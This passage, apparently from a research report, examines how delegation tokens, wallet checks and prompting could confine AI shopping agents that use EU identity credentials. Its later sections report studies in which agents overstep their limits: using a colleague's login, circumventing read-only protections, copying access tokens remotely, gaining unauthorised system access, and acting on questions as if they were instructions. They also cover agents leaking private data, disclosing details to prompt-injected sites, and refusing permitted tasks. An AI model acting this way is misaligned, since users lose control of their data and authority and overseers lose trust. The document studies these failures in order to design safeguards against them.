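The Commission has been more explicit about portraits. Regulation 2026/1731 requires the wallet to warn users when a verifier requests their portrait and to obtain their explicit confirmation. According to its preamble, the confirmation must be specific, and silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count. An instruction such as "share whatever the shop needs" would hardly satisfy that rule. Because the rule is specific to portraits, the Commission may have left room for simpler approval for an over-18 flag. According to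 *eIDAS*, a summary on the website of the wallet company iGrant.io, the regulation also removes a provision for delegating tasks to an intermediary application. Its removal makes it harder to argue that a wallet may leave approval to other software.

### WE BUILD's proposals

WE BUILD's *Trusted Identities for AI Agents* (2026) is an informal policy paper from a consortium that pilots uses of EU digital wallets. Its signatories include staff of Google, Visa Europe, Ericsson and Bosch. They want to extend the EU's identity system to agents, and they acknowledge that somebody still has to define which roles an agent can and should play among providers, users and verifiers.

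In the paper's main example, a person tells an agent to buy size 37 shoes of a particular brand and model for up to 100 euros. The agent carries cryptographic proof of this mandate and deals only with merchants that can prove they are genuine. According to the paper, EU wallets are expected to help confirm the link between the person and the agent, and to let the buyer's and seller's agents authenticate each other.

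Like the mandate Buchner describes, this one could help with Maya's subscription. But the paper is mainly about payment fraud and does not explain how a wallet should respond when an agent relays a request for personal data, or whether the mandate could replace the user's approval. Proof that a merchant is genuine would not keep Maya's age from the gambling site, since the site may be a genuine business.

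The signatories suggest that the EU bring stakeholders together to form a strategy for safe agents, that standards bodies set up groups on how wallets and agents work together, and that the EU prioritize pilots and regulate "only where strictly necessary". The last suggestion would suit companies that want to launch products soon, but it could leave the meaning of "sole control" open for years.

Agents may be shopping for people before wallets have to check registration certificates. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (August 2026) reports a forecast by Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. He expects agents to become noticeable in consumer purchasing within 12 to 18 months.

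### Approving many requests

If Maya must approve every presentation, she taps once to buy a bottle of wine. But if her agent books a holiday, she might have to approve requests from an airline, two hotels, a car-hire firm and several sites the agent tried and abandoned. The OpenID Foundation warned in a 2025 white paper of consent fatigue, in which people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them.

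Errors would add up even if Maya never got tired. Suppose she accepted unjustified requests at the 16% rate that Zingg and colleagues found for those without a detailed reason, independently each time. The probability that she would accept at least one of n such requests would be

1 − 0.84ⁿ

This comes to about 58% for five requests and 83% for ten. At the 22% rate for requests with detailed reasons, it is about 92% for ten. The true figures are probably lower, because some people are more careless than others, so the mistakes are concentrated among fewer people, though fatigue would raise the figures.

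Automatic warnings should help Maya concentrate on the requests that trigger them, but she might stop reading the rest. In its letter, AK Europa feared that users who expect automatic warnings would "blindly trust" any request without one. Compulsory certificates address its particular concern about countries that issue none. But the absence of a warning still shows only that the verifier declared the data beforehand, because no registrar has to judge whether the verifier needs that data.

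Maya would have less to read if she could approve the errand once, naming the shop, the over-18 flag and the deadline. The wallet would interrupt her only for requests outside those limits, so a message about a gambling site would be unusual enough for her to notice. This depends on the looser reading of user control, and the agent must not be able to change the limits. A delegation token might prevent it from doing so.

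### Misuses that pass the check

Registration limits what a verifier may request, so it is most useful against requests for more data than the verifier needs. But it covers only data that the wallet releases. If the agent knows Maya's birth date from an old email, it can type the date into the shop's order form, and the wallet will have no request to compare with the shop's registration.

The gambling site can register an age check as easily as the wine shop can, and its request for the over-18 flag would then be within its registration. The register's EU-wide categories distinguish several kinds of credential issuer and signature provider, but a wine shop and a gambling site both fall under "Service_Provider".

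An issuer can add finer conditions through what ETSI's specification calls an "embedded disclosure policy", a set of rules inside a credential about which verifiers may access it. An issuer could use one to restrict an age credential to alcohol sellers, if the certificates identified them reliably. But the issuer would set the policy, and Maya may want to use the same credential at a cinema next week.

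Registration could make the subscription clearer to Maya than the wallet's current information does. If the shop registered single sales and subscriptions as separate intended uses, her phone could show a different purpose for each, and she would see the word "subscription" before approving. The rules require a description of each intended use but let the shop decide what counts as a separate use. The shop can therefore cover both orders with one accurate description, "Age check for the sale of alcohol", which requires less paperwork.

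A check on what the receiving service asks for does not cover facts the agent remembers. The EU wallet's specifications include a standard way for users to ask verifiers to delete their data. Maya could use it to ask the wine shop to erase its record that she is over 18. But if the agent's provider only passed the proof along, it was not a verifier, so her request would not reach the agent's notes.

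## Can a delegation token confine an agent to one task?

If Maya approves the wine errand once, in advance, her limits have to reach whoever checks them without the agent altering them. A delegation token is a signed statement of what an agent may do on someone's behalf. It is a type of capability token. Computer scientists developed the idea of capability tokens decades before AI agents existed, to control programs that had more authority than their current job needed.

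### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

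Hardy traces the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had its own permission to write the statistics and its user's permission to write the debugging output, but no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two.

Hardy's remedy is the capability, which both identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. The compiler would have a capability for its statistics file and would need another from the user for the debugging output. The user could type the billing file's name but could not supply a capability for it.

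An agent with free use of Maya's wallet is in the same position as the compiler. Maya supplies the authority to prove her age, but a web page can supply the address to send the proof to. A capability to "prove to this wine shop that Maya is over 18" ties that authority to one address. A planted line about a "partner" site can still give the agent the gambling site's address, but the capability doesn't let the agent prove anything there.

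The comparison with a compiler is limited because programmers decide in advance which capability a compiler uses for each job. A language model chooses as it works, and the text it reads can influence the choice. If the agent also has a capability for Maya's pharmacy, a planted instruction could lead it to use that one. Capabilities protect her best when the agent has only the ones it needs for its current errand.

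### A macaroon for one bottle of wine

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a capability token whose holders can add limits but not remove them. The token uses HMAC, a standard function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, and the code doesn't reveal the key.

Suppose Maya's wallet issues a macaroon for the wine errand, and the agent has to show the macaroon whenever it asks for a presentation. The wallet keeps a secret key K and computes a chain of codes, using each code as the key for the next.

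| What the wallet adds | New signature |
|---|---|
| A random identifier | s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier) |
| Limit 1: only this shop | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, limit 1) |
| Limit 2: only the over-18 flag | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, limit 2) |
| Limit 3: one bottle of wine, single order | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, limit 3) |
| Limit 4: at most 40 euros | s₄ = HMAC(s₃, limit 4) |
| Limit 5: no later than Friday | s₅ = HMAC(s₄, limit 5) |
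| Limit 6: one use | s₆ = HMAC(s₅, limit 6) |

The agent receives the identifier, the six limits in plain text and the final signature, s₆. When the agent asks for a presentation, the wallet recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with s₆, and checks the request against each limit. If the agent had changed 40 euros to 400, the result would not match s₆.

Now suppose the agent hands the purchase to a second agent that specialises in wine, and wants it to spend no more than 25 euros. The first agent computes

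s₇ = HMAC(s₆, "at most 25 euros")

and passes on the identifier, all seven limits and s₇, but keeps s₆ to itself. The second agent can't restore the 40 euros. If it deletes the new limit, it needs s₆ for the token to pass, and it can't work backwards from s₇ to s₆. If it adds another limit of "at most 40 euros", it gets a valid signature, but the wallet requires every limit to hold, so 25 euros is still the maximum. Security engineers call this narrowing attenuation.

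The wallet can check the recipient, the attributes and the date by itself. To enforce the single use, it must record each identifier it has accepted. Both agents' tokens have the same identifier, so a purchase by either agent uses up the permission.

The item and the price are harder to check because the wallet doesn't normally see the order. But a macaroon can include a limit that requires a message signed with a particular key. Birgisson and colleagues use this kind of limit to make the bearer prove they hold a key, so a thief can't use a copied token. The wallet could use it to require an order signed by the wine shop, then read the item and price from that order.

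A limit can also require approval from a third party. Birgisson and colleagues' main example is a login service that must confirm who is using the token, and its confirmation may be valid for only minutes or seconds. Maya's wallet could require her to approve any bottle over 25 euros with a fresh tap on her phone.

### Tokens that others can check

Only the wallet can check this macaroon, because checking it requires K, and anyone who had K could issue new tokens. A shop that wants to check Maya's limits for itself needs a token with public-key signatures, which anyone can verify but only the signer can make. Birgisson and colleagues sketch such a version, in which each holder certifies a new key for the next. They preferred HMAC for speed. On their test server, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and one RSA signature took 458.

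Several newer formats use public keys. In Biscuit, each holder can append a block of restrictions, and any verifier with the issuer's public key can check the whole token. In UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Network), each link in a chain names the key that grants authority and the key that receives it, so a thief would need the recipient's private key as well as the token.

Macaroons and Biscuit narrow automatically, since every added restriction must hold. Other designs restate the permissions at each link, and the verifier has to compare each link with the one before it. Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, writes the rule as

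scope(DGᵢ₊₁) ⊆ scope(DGᵢ)

where each "delegation grant" DG is one link, and its permissions must be a subset of the previous link's. A computer can easily tell that 25 euros is less than 40. To tell whether "Champagne" falls within "wine", it needs a list of product categories that everyone in the chain accepts. Subramanian and Sengupta concede in a footnote to their September 2026 proposal for Accenture Labs that checking attenuation depends on the domain.

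Attenuation also limits what each token can spend, but not the total across tokens. In Subramanian and Sengupta's example, a user gives a coordinating agent called Atlas 5,000 dollars for a trip to Paris, and Atlas gives a flight agent a budget of 1,500. If Atlas gave four agents 1,500 dollars each, every chain would pass the check, yet together the agents could spend 6,000. Someone who sees all the payments, such as a bank, has to keep the running total.

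A verifier also needs to know which user delegated authority and which agent received it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens. A login provider issues an ID token for the user, as it does for ordinary logins, and an agent-ID token describes the agent. The user then signs a delegation token that includes references to the other two, such as their hashes, the agent's limits and an expiry date. A shop that trusts the login provider can check that a real user authorised this particular agent.

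This design extends OAuth, the system behind most requests to let one app use another. OAuth has traditionally described permissions with short labels called scopes, such as "read calendar". A later extension lets an app ask for specific actions on specific objects. According to its vendor documentation, OID4Pay's *SD-JWT VC mandate* uses this extension to specify the items in an order and the conditions that require further approval.

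OAuth's token exchange lets an agent trade a broad token for a narrower one. The agent has to ask an authorisation server to do this, whereas a macaroon's holder can narrow the macaroon without asking. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at companies including AWS and OpenAI, recommends that services made up of many programs use "transaction tokens" internally, because ordinary access tokens usually work for many transactions. A transaction token works for only one, and it fails if somebody changes details such as the amount. It would stop a thief inside the shop's systems from altering Maya's order, but it wouldn't limit what the agent orders, because the agent has already chosen by then.

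### A mandate in AP2

The most detailed designs for confining a shopping agent come from payments. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies a way for agents to prove to shops and payment companies that a user authorised a purchase. It calls its delegation tokens mandates. An open mandate contains limits on a future purchase, and a closed mandate commits the agent to one particular order. If Maya is not present when the agent buys the wine, the process works as follows:

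1. The agent drafts her limits and adds its own public key and an expiry time.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a wallet screen, shows her the limits. It must run on ordinary code with no language model. Once she approves, it returns two signed open mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment.
3. The shop prepares the order and signs it.
4. The agent signs closed mandates that contain a hash of the shop's order, and sends them with the open ones.
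5. The shop checks the signatures, the hash and every limit on the checkout before completing the sale. The payment companies do the same for the payment.
6. The shop and the payment processor return signed receipts.

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* can limit the shops and the items, and its *Payment Mandate* can limit the amount, the payee and whether payments may recur. Maya's subscription would therefore fail both checks, because the order is not for one bottle and the payment repeats. AP2 is the first mechanism discussed so far that gives the shop both her instruction and a duty to check it.

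The rule against using a mandate twice is weaker because the agent's own software has to follow it, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. The agent must not present an open mandate again unless it has received a signed rejection for the previous attempt. A shop could recognise a mandate it had already accepted, but if Maya had allowed three shops, each might be receiving the mandate for the first time. AP2's current specification doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so the 25-euro sub-agent would need another mechanism.

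AP2 has a sensible default for shops that don't take part. UCP's *Checkout Capability*, part of a shopping standard that works with AP2, requires the user to complete the purchase by hand unless the AP2 extension is in use, so an agent without a mandate can fill the basket but can't place the order.

### The bare credential

Proof of age has no such default. A gambling site that accepts Maya's age credential by itself doesn't check her mandate, so the agent can leave it out. Her limits work only if someone refuses to accept or release the credential without a matching token.

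Saavedra Martinez proposes a verifier that checks the credential, the proof that the presenter controls the right key, the chain of delegation grants, the verifier's policy and the revocation status, and accepts only if every check passes. The work is at the prototype stage, and its data format includes a delegation chain only "if present". The chain has to be optional because people also present their own credentials. An agent that controls Maya's key can therefore leave out the chain and make its presentations look like hers.

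A wallet can make the token harder to leave out by signing it together with the credential. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes a process in which the agent asks the wallet for a presentation and includes the proposed mandate in the request. The wallet shows the user the mandate, then creates a key-binding signature that covers both the mandate and the attributes the user reveals. In AP2's example, the credential represents a payment card, and the user reveals the card's last four digits, its network and an identifier.

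If Maya's agent held an age credential instead, one signature would cover both her over-18 flag and her limits. The agent could not remove the limits without also losing the key binding, which proves that the presentation came from her wallet. A gambling site would refuse the presentation if it required key binding and followed AP2's rule that a verifier must reject any limit it can't interpret. But a site that doesn't check key binding would accept the credential with the limits removed, and a site that doesn't support AP2 might check the signature and ignore the mandate inside it.

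Current standards don't close this gap for proofs of age. AP2 defines only checkout and payment mandates, though it lets others define new types. Mastercard has published a similar design, Verifiable Intent, and says integration with verifiable credentials will come over time. The x401 protocol lets agents present identity credentials but makes proof of delegation optional.

Commercial incentives may not close this gap either. A wine shop has a reason to check a payment mandate, because it may need evidence if Maya disputes the charge. A gambling site has to establish that its customers are adults, but it gains little by asking whether a customer sent her agent there. Issuers could help by marking some credentials as valid only with a mandate, in a field that the agent can't change, but they would still need to persuade verifiers to respect the mark.

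It is more dependable for the wallet to check the token before it creates the presentation. The gambling site then never receives a proof, so its cooperation doesn't matter. The macaroon in the example works this way, and it requires that the agent have no other way to make the wallet sign. The wallet could also ask for the shop's signed order, which AP2 already requires shops to produce, and put a hash of it in the presentation. If the agent then tried to use the proof for a subscription, the shop could detect that the hash belonged to a different order, but only if it compared the hash with the subscription order.

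### The purpose field

Subramanian and Sengupta list "the purpose of the transaction" among the limits a token can encode, along with budgets and permissions to read or write. A shop can check some of these limits more fully than others. It can compare a price with a 40-euro limit, or a product code with a list. If the purpose field contains "a present for my sister", the shop can confirm that Maya signed those words, but it cannot tell whether this bottle is for her sister.

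Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* separates enforceable limits on the amount, payee and merchant from descriptive fields, which are only informational. AP2 is stricter, requiring anyone who defines a new type of limit to supply a procedure for evaluating it. The evaluation must run in deterministic code, so it can't ask a language model whether a purchase fits its stated purpose. An unknown limit counts as a failure, so a free-text purpose written as a limit would block every purchase.

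If Maya later complains about the subscription, her signed description is still evidence of what she asked for, and AP2's mandates and receipts are meant to be used as evidence in disputes. The description might also affect the shop's position under data-protection law, since a shop that accepted a mandate for one bottle would find it hard to argue that she expected it to use the proof for monthly deliveries.

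### From a spoken request to limits

Maya is more likely to say "get me a decent red for Friday, nothing over forty" than to list six limits. Her request doesn't specify whether the 40 euros includes delivery, or whether the wine must arrive by Friday or only be ordered by then. AP2 leaves these decisions to the shopping agent, and the method is outside the specification. The agent therefore drafts the limits that will bind it, and Maya's protection is seeing the draft on the trusted surface before anything is signed.

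South and colleagues suggest a similar division of work, in which a language model turns a user's plain-language instructions into formal rules and the user reviews them. In their example, a user gives an agent access to the directories about "projectAlpha" but not to the financial folders, and the model translates the exception into a ban on "financials2023". That rule would not cover a folder for the following year. South and colleagues acknowledge that users may miss subtle errors of this kind, and that rules can go out of date as new files or services appear.

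They also warn that a prompt injection could lead the model to write broader rules than the user intended. They say that keeping the instructions about limits separate from the ordinary conversation makes this less likely. Drafting the limits before opening any web page would help Maya's agent, though it may not yet know which shop has the wine.

South and colleagues would base security on resources rather than tasks, because it is easier to list the files, websites or accounts an agent may use than to define a task such as "buy a decent red". They treat plain-language task descriptions as additional guidance, and suggest asking the user about anything the resource rules neither allow nor forbid.

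Splitting the errand in two avoids some of the guesswork in Subramanian and Sengupta's Paris trip. The agents first receive tokens that let them search and reserve but not pay. Once the traveller approves the whole plan, Atlas revokes these tokens and issues new ones for the bookings, with more precise amounts. Maya's agent could likewise reserve a bottle, show it to her, and get permission to prove her age for that order alone. She would then know exactly what she was approving, but she would have to be available when the agent found the wine, and the agent would save her only the search.

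An agent may ask the user for confirmation in its own chat window, but Kasselman and colleagues say that her click there is not enough to authorise anything. The agent should turn the confirmation into a request to the authorisation server, which can send a notification to her phone. Otherwise, the only evidence that she agreed to a subscription, for example, might be the agent's own report.

### Taking permission back

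On Thursday, Maya's sister brings a bottle, and Maya cancels the errand. If her own wallet checks the macaroon, it can delete the identifier, and every token derived from it stops working, including the sub-agent's. If the shop checks the token without contacting anyone, it has no way to learn that she has changed her mind. Subramanian and Sengupta call revocation of such offline tokens "extremely hard or even impossible", and consider a short delay for an online check worthwhile in most cases. They give three alternatives to a single central service:

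- Tokens could expire after about five minutes, so that the agent has to keep renewing them. Once Maya cancels, the next renewal fails.
- Each token could refer to its parent, and the shop could check every token back to Maya's. She could then cancel the whole errand or just the sub-agent's part, but longer chains would take longer to check.
- The shop could consult a cryptographic accumulator, a short published value that represents all valid tokens. Each token comes with a proof that it is included, and that proof fails after revocation. The cryptography is complex to manage.

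The first option still gives the agent up to five minutes to buy the wine. It also requires Maya's wallet or some other service to be online whenever the agent renews. Online checks can reveal when and where she shops. Saavedra Martinez notes that status queries may leak access patterns unless verifiers group them or send them through an intermediary.

Revoking a token only stops future uses. If the agent has already sent the over-18 flag to the gambling site, revoking the token doesn't remove the flag from the site's records.

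### The privacy cost of stating a purpose

A token that tells a shop more about Maya's errand also gives it more to record. Flanagan (2026) raises this objection in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, warning that agents' transactions may reveal what people are trying to do, the constraints they face and the decisions they are willing to delegate. She compares knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing that they told an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. She worries most about identifiers that would let companies connect a person's activities in different areas of life.

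Maya's limits are less sensitive, but revealing them could still cost her money. A shop that can read "at most 40 euros" has little reason to offer her the bottle for 28.

One answer is to show each party only the limits it has to check. In AP2, the shop receives the checkout mandate and the payment companies receive the payment mandate, so a spending limit in the payment mandate doesn't have to reach the shop. The agent must also withhold limits irrelevant to the order. If Maya had approved three shops, each could learn that it was on the list without seeing the other two. This works less well when one company fills several roles, which AP2 allows.

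Kasselman and colleagues suggest using opaque tokens where privacy matters. The shop receives a meaningless string and checks with an authorisation server what the token permits. This reveals less to the shop, but it may reveal every purchase to the server's operator. South and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with the login providers in their design.

A token can also state a limit without giving the reason for it. The airline needs to know that the traveller must land by nine, but not that the traveller has an interview at ten. Flanagan points out that an agent can show it has authority for an action without identifying the person who gave it. But an unusual limit can hint at its reason, and a delivery address identifies Maya even if the token doesn't name her.

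The subscription is the hardest case for privacy, because catching it requires either showing the shop Maya's instruction or sending the order to her wallet. Sending the order to her wallet gives up less privacy, since the wallet is on her own device and she already knows what she wants to buy.

### The four misuses

How a token affects each misuse depends on who checks the token. The last column assumes that the agent can't make the wallet sign without a token.

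| Misuse | Nobody requires the token | The shop or site checks it | The wallet checks it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recipient | Not stopped | Stopped if the gambling site cooperates | Stopped |
| Wrong task | Not stopped | Stopped if the token limits the order to one bottle | Stopped if the wallet sees the order and the shop keeps to it |
| Excess data | Not stopped | The shop can refuse the data but has already received them | Stopped |
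| Remembered fact | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

A delegation token can't confine a remembered fact to one task, because the agent doesn't need a token to use its own notes. Delegation schemes can also add to those notes. An agent following AP2 stores the open mandate, the closed mandate and the receipt after each successful purchase, so that it can narrow or retire the mandate and keep evidence for disputes. If the agent bought wine for Maya, those records would preserve evidence that she is an adult long after the token had expired.

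## Will the agent itself keep to the purpose?

When no software checks an act, such as the use of a remembered fact, Maya depends on the agent to behave as she intended. Developers have three main ways to encourage this behaviour. They can put rules such as "share personal data only when the task requires it" in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. They can train the model on examples of good and bad disclosures, so that it tends to hold back irrelevant facts even without a rule to do so. They can also have it reason before each disclosure about who is asking, why, and whether Maya would expect them to receive the data.

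### Cases that nobody foresaw

These methods only make misuse less likely, but they can handle situations that no rule describes. Suppose the wine shop's checkout page sends the agent to the website of an outside company that checks ages for the shop. A wallet that is allowed to prove Maya's age only to the shop will refuse the request, and the order will fail. If Maya loosens the rule to cover "the shop and its partners", the gambling site can pass itself off as a partner. An agent that reads both websites can work out that one company is checking her age for the wine order and the other wants a new customer.

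The agent could also notice that an offer labelled "single order" renews every month. Ordinary software compares a request with terms someone wrote in advance, but a language model can consider what the request is for. When the agent uses a fact it remembers, this judgement may be Maya's only protection at that moment.

### The first tests

Researchers at Stanford, Northeastern and Harvard built *PrivacyLens*, a 2024 test of whether agents respect privacy norms when they act. It has 493 scenarios, which *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes as drawn from privacy regulations, crowdsourced norms and earlier research. The agent finds private information while using its tools, then has to act for the user, for example by sending an email. It fails if the action reveals something the recipient shouldn't learn. An agent built on GPT-4 leaked information in 25.68% of cases, although nobody was attacking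 it.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on working copies of Reddit, GitLab (a site for software projects) and an online shop. Each of the 246 tasks came with a conversation or document that contained the information the agent needed and some sensitive facts it didn't need. In one, a couple discuss buying a television and also mention their prescriptions, and the agent has to add the television to a wish list. GPT-4o revealed irrelevant sensitive facts in 36% of tasks and completed 46%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet revealed such facts in 10% and completed 35%.

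The type of task made a large difference. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, 22 of the 42 that involved writing to the shop through its contact form, and 1 of the 26 wish-list tasks. Maya's agent may therefore be more likely to reveal too much in a message to the wine shop than in an order form.

Models' answers to questions about privacy were a poor guide to their behavior. GPT-4o-mini gave the privacy-protecting answer 89% of the time but protected the private facts in only 54% of its tasks. Zharmagambetov and colleagues conclude that such questions overestimate how well models protect privacy, but their comparison appears to list task-success scores in place of privacy scores. The two Llama models behaved better than their answers suggested when judged by the privacy scores reported elsewhere in the paper.

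*PrivacyFlow* (2026) points out that AgentDAM counts any use of the sensitive data as a leak, regardless of the recipient. AgentDAM therefore tests whether an agent leaves out irrelevant facts, but not whether the agent can tell the right recipient from the wrong one.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models reveal remembered facts in tasks where they don't belong. It uses ten invented people, with an average of 147 attributes and 45 tasks each. For example, one man's high blood pressure belongs in a message to his doctor but not in one to his financial adviser. The violation score is the share of attributes that a model reveals at least once in a task where they don't belong. GPT-5's score rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the model attempted each task five times.

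GPT-5 also included only 57% of the facts its tasks required. GPT-4o had a lower violation score, 14.8%, but included only 44% of them. Models often identified the right area of someone's life but shared unnecessary details from it. Similarly, an agent might correctly see that Maya's age matters but send her whole birth date.

One weakness of the test is that GPT-5 was assessed partly against its own judgments, because it produced the labels for what was appropriate to share. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that many of the released labels are also blank, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

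### Agents in 2026

Newer models complete far more tasks, but many still disclose too much. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a job candidate, and an agent built on GPT-6 Astra sends the hiring manager a sensitive background-check record. The table shows six of the agents. A framework is the software that connects a model to its tools.

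| Model and framework | Completed the task | Leaked on the first run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Grok 4.6, OpenAI Agents SDK | 95.5% | 88.1% | 95.7% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

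These percentages don't predict how often an agent would leak in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. They also worded the instructions to make leaking tempting, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing. The agents never saw the privacy rules they were judged by. The comparison between agents is more informative. All of them completed nearly every task, yet some leaked almost three times as often as others. The same model also leaked more in one framework than in another, so a provider can't rely on a model's score without testing its own product.

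Agents leaked less of the data that looks sensitive. On average, they leaked 17.1% of protected credit-card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, compared with 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences.

In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios, also selected to be difficult. Their results distinguish careful agents from those that simply refuse. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of scenarios and refused 1.7%. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% and refused 41.9%, so it leaked in 32.4% of the scenarios it attempted. If an agent refuses to buy wine for Maya, her age stays private, but she has to buy the wine herself.

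In most of that study, the agents read a text description of the user's apps. When Opus 4.7 had to operate the apps on screen, it leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message or other result. The sample is small, but it gives no reason to think agents become more careful when doing real work.

### No test with an age credential

There appears to be no published test in which an agent receives an identity or age credential for one task and then has a tempting opportunity to use it for another. The evidence on personal data partly applies to credentials, because in both cases the agent must decide whether a disclosure fits what the user asked for.

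The leak rates may overstate the danger for credentials. In most of these tests, the agent leaks a detail in a message it was going to write anyway. To show a credential, an agent has to make a separate request to the wallet, which gives it another chance to consider whether the disclosure is appropriate. The low leak rate for AgentDAM's wish lists also suggests that agents leak less when they aren't writing free text.

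On the other hand, "over 18" looks harmless. If agents guard data according to how sensitive it looks, they may treat Maya's flag more like her taste in music than her passport number. Maya also gave the agent the proof herself, so the agent may assume she would approve of reusing it.

The tests provide the least evidence about the subscription. They count a disclosure as wrong if the recipient shouldn't have the fact at all. The wine shop is supposed to learn that Maya is an adult, so an agent that used the proof to open a subscription would get a perfect privacy score.

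This would not be hard to test directly. Researchers could give an agent a wallet, Maya's instruction and a simulated wine shop, then add a discounted subscription to some runs and a link to a partner gambling site to others. They would count the credential presentations and orders that Maya hadn't asked for, and how often she got her bottle. To test whether the agent reuses a fact it remembers, they could start a new task a week later and see whether it used her age.

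Two new benchmarks cover parts of that last case. *HEAMS* (2026) tests whether memory systems disclose stored information only when it is appropriate for the recipient and the task's purpose, and whether they delete it on request. *Loose Lips* (2026) extends CIMemories to conversations between agents, in which one agent could tell another that Maya is an adult.

### Misreading the task

An agent may overstep because it has misunderstood what the user wants. In one of Goel and Gurevych's scenarios, a user asks Claude Opus 4.7 to send a colleague, Nora, the remaining items on a to-do list. The agent sends all 12, including appointments with a plumber and a vet. It follows the request literally but fails to recognize that the purpose is to give Nora a status update.

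Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, found that agents can also mistake a question for an instruction. They took 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, cut each one off partway, and had a language model play the user from there. When this simulated user asked only questions, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, changed files in 31 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15, and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. One user asked how feasible a change was and learned that the agent had already made it. Some of the edits affected only comments or notes, but a purchase would be harder to excuse. For example, if Maya asked whether the shop offers a monthly subscription, the agent might sign her up for one.

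### Overeagerness

An agent can also understand its task but exceed its authority in order to finish it. Another of Lim and Neo's set-ups comes closest to testing credential misuse. The user asks the agent to publish some code, the user's login fails, and a colleague's working login is in a nearby file. Depending on which of the three models was used, the agent used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so most often. In one run, it reasoned that "switching accounts might be risky" and then switched. When the simulated user objected, it used the colleague's account again to undo the change.

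The true rates could be higher, because in some sessions the agent never came across the login. The comparison with Maya is also imperfect, because her agent would be using her own proof on her behalf, not a login that plainly belongs to a colleague, and so might be less hesitant.

An explicit prohibition helps some models more than others. When Lim and Neo made a file read-only, each of the three models got round the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, possibly because they thought the restriction was a fault. Lim and Neo then added a written rule against editing such files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 sessions. It is therefore worth telling the agent "Use this proof only for the wine", but Maya can't assume that every model will obey.

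Developers describe similar behaviour in their system cards, the reports they publish about a model's abilities and risks. Lim and Neo recount that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had copied access tokens to a remote computer to restart a stalled job, though the user had only asked it to keep the job alive. Anthropic reported rare attempts by Claude Mythos 5 to get round restrictions to achieve a user's goal, and Moonshot reported "excessive proactiveness" in Kimi K3.

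During security tests in 2026, with the usual safeguards off, several Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, and at least one used credentials it had come across. Anthropic attributes this to the models' recklessness and biased reasoning while pursuing the assigned task, and considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

Outside coding, *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen et al.) found that models prioritized completing a task over an accompanying privacy request in up to 86% of cases. The study tested older models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, on descriptions of physical settings, so the figure shows a tendency rather than how often current models do this.

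### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an outsider supplies the new purpose. *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2025) examined agents that carry personal details to compromised websites while doing ordinary jobs such as booking flights. Deceptive websites still work against newer agents. Without any privacy guidance, frontier agents have given highly sensitive personal details to such sites in 54% to 93% of test cases, but never to comparable honest sites.

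These rates apply once an agent has reached a website built to deceive it. Maya's risk also depends on how often her errands take the agent to such a site. An agent that compares prices across many unfamiliar shops will reach more of them than one that goes straight to a shop she named.

Injection also exploits the flexibility that makes behavioural enforcement useful. An agent that can recognise a legitimate age-checking company from its website can be fooled by a fake website with the same description. Maya can reduce misreadings by giving clearer instructions, but a skilled attacker can write text that seems consistent with them.

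### What better prompts achieve

Goel and Gurevych tested three privacy prompts on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One required the agent, before writing anything, to name the recipient and the norms for what that recipient should see. With that prompt, the average leak rate in attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%. The share of outputs that contained everything necessary rose from 63.2% to 86.3%, perhaps because thinking about the recipient also made it clearer what to include.

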